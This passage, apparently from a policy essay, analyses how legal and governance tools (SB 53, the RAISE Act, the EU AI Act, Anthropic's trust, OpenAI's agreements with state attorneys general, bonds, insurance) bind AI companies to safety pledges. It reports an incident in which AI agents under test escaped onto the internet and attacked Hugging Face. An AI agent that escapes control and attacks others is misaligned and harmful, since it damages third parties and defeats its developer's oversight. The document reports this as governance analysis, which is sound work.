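The end of the lockup may therefore help show why cautious employees stay. Once they have sold their shares, they can afford to resign or speak out. If many are staying only for the money, they may leave in 2027. If they remain, that would be somewhat better evidence that they still believe in the company.

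Anthropic has also given employees a small formal role through Class E shares, which have no economic rights and carry votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, employees could refuse to help the founders overrule it, which is more than Google's engineers could do in 2025. But this would not let them stop a release that the founders and the trust both wanted.

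### Will the people who paid still decide?

A signal predicts a company's conduct only as far as the people who paid for it will still be deciding when the promise becomes expensive. Suppose a costly signal convinces an observer that a group of people would keep a promise with a probability of 90%, while anyone else in their place would keep it with a probability of 40%. If *r* is the chance that the group will make the decision, the chance that the company keeps its promise is

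0.9*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.4 + 0.5*r*.

If the group is certain to decide, the chance is 90%. If it has an even chance of deciding, that falls to 65%, and if it has no say, the observer's estimate stays at 40% despite the signal. A larger sacrifice might raise the 90% but would not change *r*, the chance that the group decides. Google's engineers could have sacrificed much more in 2018 without gaining any right to decide in 2025.

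Holding a title is not enough to count as "deciding." OpenAI's directors had the legal power to decide, so an outsider who looked only at the company's documents would have set *r* close to 1 for them. The staff and investors showed that *r* was much lower for any decision they would refuse to accept.

For Anthropic's founders, *r* should stay high for some time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the controlling share lapses only after fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. If each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving every year, there is about a 90% chance that at least three remain after ten years. A single chief executive with the same yearly chance of leaving would have only a 60% chance of remaining that long. However, several founders could leave together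 after a quarrel, and the three who stayed might be the least cautious.

By this test, the delayed release of Claude in 2022 is still relevant to Anthropic's conduct, because Amodei made that decision and still runs the company. But the test covers only who makes the decisions. As in the earlier decay calculation, those people's aims can also change, especially if founders keep control for twenty years.

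A company could raise *r* by giving a lasting vote to the people whose pressure produced a pledge. For instance, after its engineers' protest led it to ban weapons work in 2018, Google could have promised not to remove the ban without its engineers' consent. By 2025, however, many of the engineers would have been different people, and they too would have owned shares.

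## Legal documents: what binds later managers to a pledge

Google's managers could delete the ban on weapons work because no law, charter or contract required anyone else's consent. A legal document can bind managers who did not make the original pledge. How tightly it binds them depends on what the company loses by breaking the pledge, who can enforce it, who can change its terms, and whether it survives new leaders or owners.

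### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including dangerous abilities, outside assessment and the security of model weights. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law doesn't require it to hold back a model that crosses a threshold. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the law leaves companies to design their own practices and lets government bodies check their claims.

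If a developer doesn't follow its own framework, only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

In the running example, releasing a failed model brings in $150 million. Even if the attorney general were certain to win every case, the developer would have to commit 150 violations before the fines cancelled its gain. If the chance of winning each case were one in two, it would take 300 violations. The law doesn't say how to count violations, so a court might find several in one release, but 150 seems unlikely.

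The law's main weakness is that the developer can rewrite the framework without anyone's approval, and a larger fine would not fix that. After a material change, the developer has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The 30 days seem to start when the change is made, so a developer might loosen its framework, release a model and explain afterwards, a delay that Anthropic's own policy does not allow.

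The developer in the earlier example would lose 300 in reputation by openly breaking its promise, but only 80 by withdrawing it first. SB 53's fine raises the loss from an open breach to 301 and leaves the loss from withdrawal at 80. Releasing the model is worth 150, so the developer withdraws the promise by rewriting its framework, releases the model and gains 70. It would do the same if the fine were 1,000.

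The duty to publish a justification may help more than the fine. Nearly a third of the corporate emissions targets for 2020 disappeared without any media coverage. A developer covered by SB 53 can't legally drop a safety threshold so quietly. If critics read its justification and made it lose more than 150 by withdrawing, instead of 80, the developer would keep its promise.

The law also makes secret breaches riskier. It bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith, and it protects employees in risk-management roles who report violations.

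However, a law that enforces a company's own words gives the company a reason to choose vague ones. A developer can hardly break a framework that says "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause." Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory duties. If that is the document SB 53 makes enforceable, the attorney general can't fine Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply.

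### Enforcement in 2026

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this classification required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

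OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It judged that the model could not, though it had no definitive way to measure this. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it didn't look ambiguous to him.

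So a developer may not need to rewrite a promise if it can reinterpret it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and don't violate it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

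A more serious case followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

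*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other incidents count if they cause catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of such harm.

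The state investigated anyway. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September, and Bonta sued the company on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That resembles the kind of breach SB 53 covers, but the caption of the complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

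Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order would take more from a developer that had profited more, whereas SB 53's fine stays the same regardless of profit. An unfair-competition case can also rest on a company's past public statements, so rewriting a pledge doesn't remove the risk of a lawsuit. General laws may therefore deter a large developer more than the law written for it, although the state must persuade a court that the company's statements were misleading or its conduct unlawful.

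### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state could not enforce it in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and the final version cut both by 90%. The maximum fines would have exceeded the temptation of 150 after six violations under the original amounts, but would do so only after 51 under the final ones.

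The attorney general brings cases under this law too, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private citizens can't sue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final version lacks third-party audits and whistleblower protections, which would have made breaches easier to detect.

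New York's law may bind later managers more tightly than California's in one respect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. The office might, for example, ask for more detail than a company would choose to give. California's law has no equivalent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that legislators removed the attorney general's power to update the law's key definitions, so a developer that built an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would stay outside the law until the Legislature acted.

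The European Union relies less on a company's own text. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can do so. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework and can revise it, but has to give the EU's AI Office the new version. The duties in the act still apply after a revision, and they also apply to companies that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did.

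The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $5 billion, 3% is $150 million, the same as the temptation. The maximum rises as the company's turnover grows. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But the act postponed the power to fine until August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use it.

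### Anthropic's trust

A company can also change who makes its decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, a special class that lets it elect and remove directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company. A trustee therefore loses no money if a delay cuts the share price, unlike the founders and most of the staff.

Anthropic forfeits no money by breaking a promise, so the trust is not a hostage. Anthropic's directors could lose their seats, but the trustees have no general power to stop a release. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and by then the model might be on sale.

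*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can act without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" to protect shareholders' interests. The required majority rises over time because the company expected the need for commitment to grow as its technology became more powerful.

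A rising threshold makes sense because the temptation to remove the trust would probably rise too. But the shareholders, who would gain most from a forbidden release, can also remove the trustees' powers. The arrangement therefore protects a pledge better against a new chief executive than against determined owners.

The trust kept its power over the board in the November 2026 share offering, but control among the shareholders passed to the founders. Outside investors will find it hard to weaken the trust if the founders support it. If the founders turn against it, the trustees will face a single powerful group instead of many scattered shareholders.

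### Public benefit status

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This status protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, but does little to make other directors do so. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors strike that balance. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Members of the public can't sue on those grounds, even if a dangerous model might harm them.

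Owners can also give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's company xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. The public had not noticed for more than a year, so the change can hardly have hurt the company's reputation much. A single controlling owner can make such a promise and withdraw it without persuading anyone else.

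### OpenAI's terms with two states

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave outsiders more of a role. The company turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit foundation. As a charity, the foundation answered to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and either could have challenged the plan in court.

In return for California dropping its objections, OpenAI agreed to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in the state, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published more specific terms. On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation appoints and removes those directors, and its safety committee can halt a release.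 OpenAI must also tell Delaware in advance about significant governance changes.

These terms would remain in force if OpenAI's chief executive left, and an official outside the company can object if OpenAI abandons them. But they set no financial penalty, and "prioritise safety" is too vague to settle whether OpenAI should release a particular model. Staff could also resist the committee, as they resisted the directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023.

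The attorneys general may also lose interest in enforcing a pledge. The Economic Security Project published a campaigner's appeal to Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI before the company's initial public offering, but he can decline. Enforcement of OpenAI's terms therefore depends partly on who the next attorneys general are.

### Contracts and bonds

A company can also bind itself by contract. In the best-known proposal for AI, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), an AI company would promise to donate a large part of any extremely high profits, for example those above 1% of the world's economic output.

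Such a promise is easiest to get early, while the profits seem remote. But outsiders learn little from an early signature about whether a company is careful or opportunistic, because either kind would expect to pay almost nothing. The clause could still bind later managers who had never agreed with it.

The clause would affect a safety pledge only indirectly. If it took half of a company's extra profit, a temptation of 150 would shrink to 75, and a forfeit of 75 would be enough to deter an opportunistic firm. But a clause that starts at 1% of world output would leave the temptation at 150 for any company earning less than that. A company that earned that much might also have the money and influence to resist paying.

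A safety bond held in escrow would address the pledge directly. A buyer of the company's shares would take over the bond contract, but a buyer of only its models and equipment might be able to avoid taking on the contract, so the agreement should require repayment or a new bond before any such sale.

The two sides of a contract can usually agree to change it, so a bond can fail even when it is large enough to deter the developer from breaking its pledge. Suppose the developer must pay a customer 300 if it releases a failed model, and it would gain 150 from the release. Without a waiver, the developer would keep its promise and the customer would get nothing. If the developer instead pays the customer 100 to waive the bond and then releases the model, both are better off, but the public loses the protection. A trustee with a legal duty to the public would be a better holder of the bond than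 a customer who is free to sell a waiver.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to watch AI developers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, along with wider liability for the harm they cause. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can charge careless developers more, or cover only developers that promise to withhold failed models.

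Insurance can also weaken deterrence. If an accident costs 1,000 and the policy pays 900, the developer loses only 100 unless its premiums rise. To preserve deterrence, the insurer has to find out how the developer behaves and adjust premiums before anything goes wrong. That is hard for catastrophes, because insurers have no record of past losses and the damage could exceed what they can pay.

| Instrument | What the company loses by breaking its word | Who can enforce it | Who can change the terms | Effect of new leaders or owners |
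|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | The company can rewrite its framework; legislators can change the law | Binds them, but they can rewrite the framework |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | New York's attorney general | Legislators; a state office can add rules | Binds them |
| EU AI Act and code | Up to 3% of turnover, and possibly access to the market | European Commission | The company can revise its framework but not its duties under the act | Binds them |
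| Anthropic's trust | No money, but directors can lose their seats | The trustees | Trustees and shareholders together, or a large majority of shareholders | Survives new leaders; owners with enough votes can end it |
| Public benefit status | No fixed sum | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders | New owners can drop it |
| OpenAI's terms with the states | No fixed sum, but a committee can halt a release | The foundation and two attorneys general | OpenAI, though officials may object | Survives new leaders if officials keep watching |
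| Windfall clause | A share of extreme profits | Whoever holds the contract | Both parties, by agreement | Stays with the company |
| Safety bond in escrow | The deposit | The escrow agent or the beneficiary | Both parties, by agreement | New managers can't withdraw the money |
| Compulsory insurance | Higher premiums or loss of cover | The insurer and a regulator | Legislators, and the insurer at renewal | Applies as long as the company operates |

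### Why rivals can't simply sign an agreement

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its rivals had not made the same promise. The obvious remedy is a contract in which every developer promises to hold back dangerous models if the others do. In simulations by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, such agreements often reduced unsafe development.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products looks much like a cartel's promise to limit supply. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

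On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now runs Musk's AI business. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

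Public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because each leader might favour a slowdown for their own reasons. A signed contract with penalties would be much stronger evidence. To identify a cartel, a court would look for the same features that make a mutual promise believable, such as companies monitoring each other and punishing whoever defects. Companies can more safely make separate promises, but then none of them can enforce the others' promises.

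Possible antitrust damages also give companies a reason to break a pledge to pause together. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their loss, so if a joint pause cost customers 100, the companies might owe 300 for keeping their promise. This potential liability adds to the temptation *T* in the condition *F* ≥ *T* − *v*.

### Regulation that companies might want

A law can impose the same restraint on every developer without any agreement between them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows why companies might prefer such a law and how a weak one can make products less safe.

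Their model concerns two companies in a supply chain instead of two rivals. A builder develops a general-purpose model and brings its safety up to a level *g*. A specialist, such as a maker of medical software, then adapts it and can raise the safety further, to *d*. Safer products earn more, and each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. In a simple version where they split the revenue equally, the builder's profit is

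*d*/2 − *g*²

and the specialist's is

*d*/2 − (*d* − *g*)².

With no regulation, the builder stops at 0.25 and the specialist at 0.5. The table compares this with two possible laws.

| Law | Builder's safety level | Final safety level | Builder's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Builder must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

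The law in the second row requires less safety than the companies would have provided anyway, yet it lowers the final level of safety. The builder knows that the specialist has to reach 0.4, so it spends nothing on safety and leaves all the work to the specialist. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it doesn't drop out. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak requirement on specialists alone will reduce safety however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

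The stricter law in the last row doubles the safety level and raises both profits. The companies couldn't achieve this by promising each other to reach the same levels. Once the builder had reached 0.5, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and earn 0.31 instead of 0.25. The builder would then earn only 0.125, less than with no promise. It would expect this and refuse to invest so much. Both companies would therefore be willing to pay for a law that held them to the higher levels.

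Some developers have asked for regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, said in August 2026 that the law should go further. But an expert told the magazine that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, and the company had reason to look responsible a month after the Hugging Face attack.

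The model fits SB 53 only loosely. California regulates the builders, so the law doesn't have the flaw that makes safety fall in the second row. But Laufer and colleagues assume that regulators set the required level and severely punish anyone who misses it, whereas SB 53 lets each developer choose its own level and fines it at most $1 million per violation. That gives a developer little assurance that its rivals will hold back.

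The specific rules a company asks for may show which motive is stronger. Extra paperwork burdens small developers much more than large ones, so an opportunistic market leader might welcome it. A company that wanted to bind itself would have more reason to support fines that grow with revenue, or a ban on loosening a framework just before releasing a model that the old framework would have blocked. An opportunistic developer that expected to build such a model would lose a lot from that ban.
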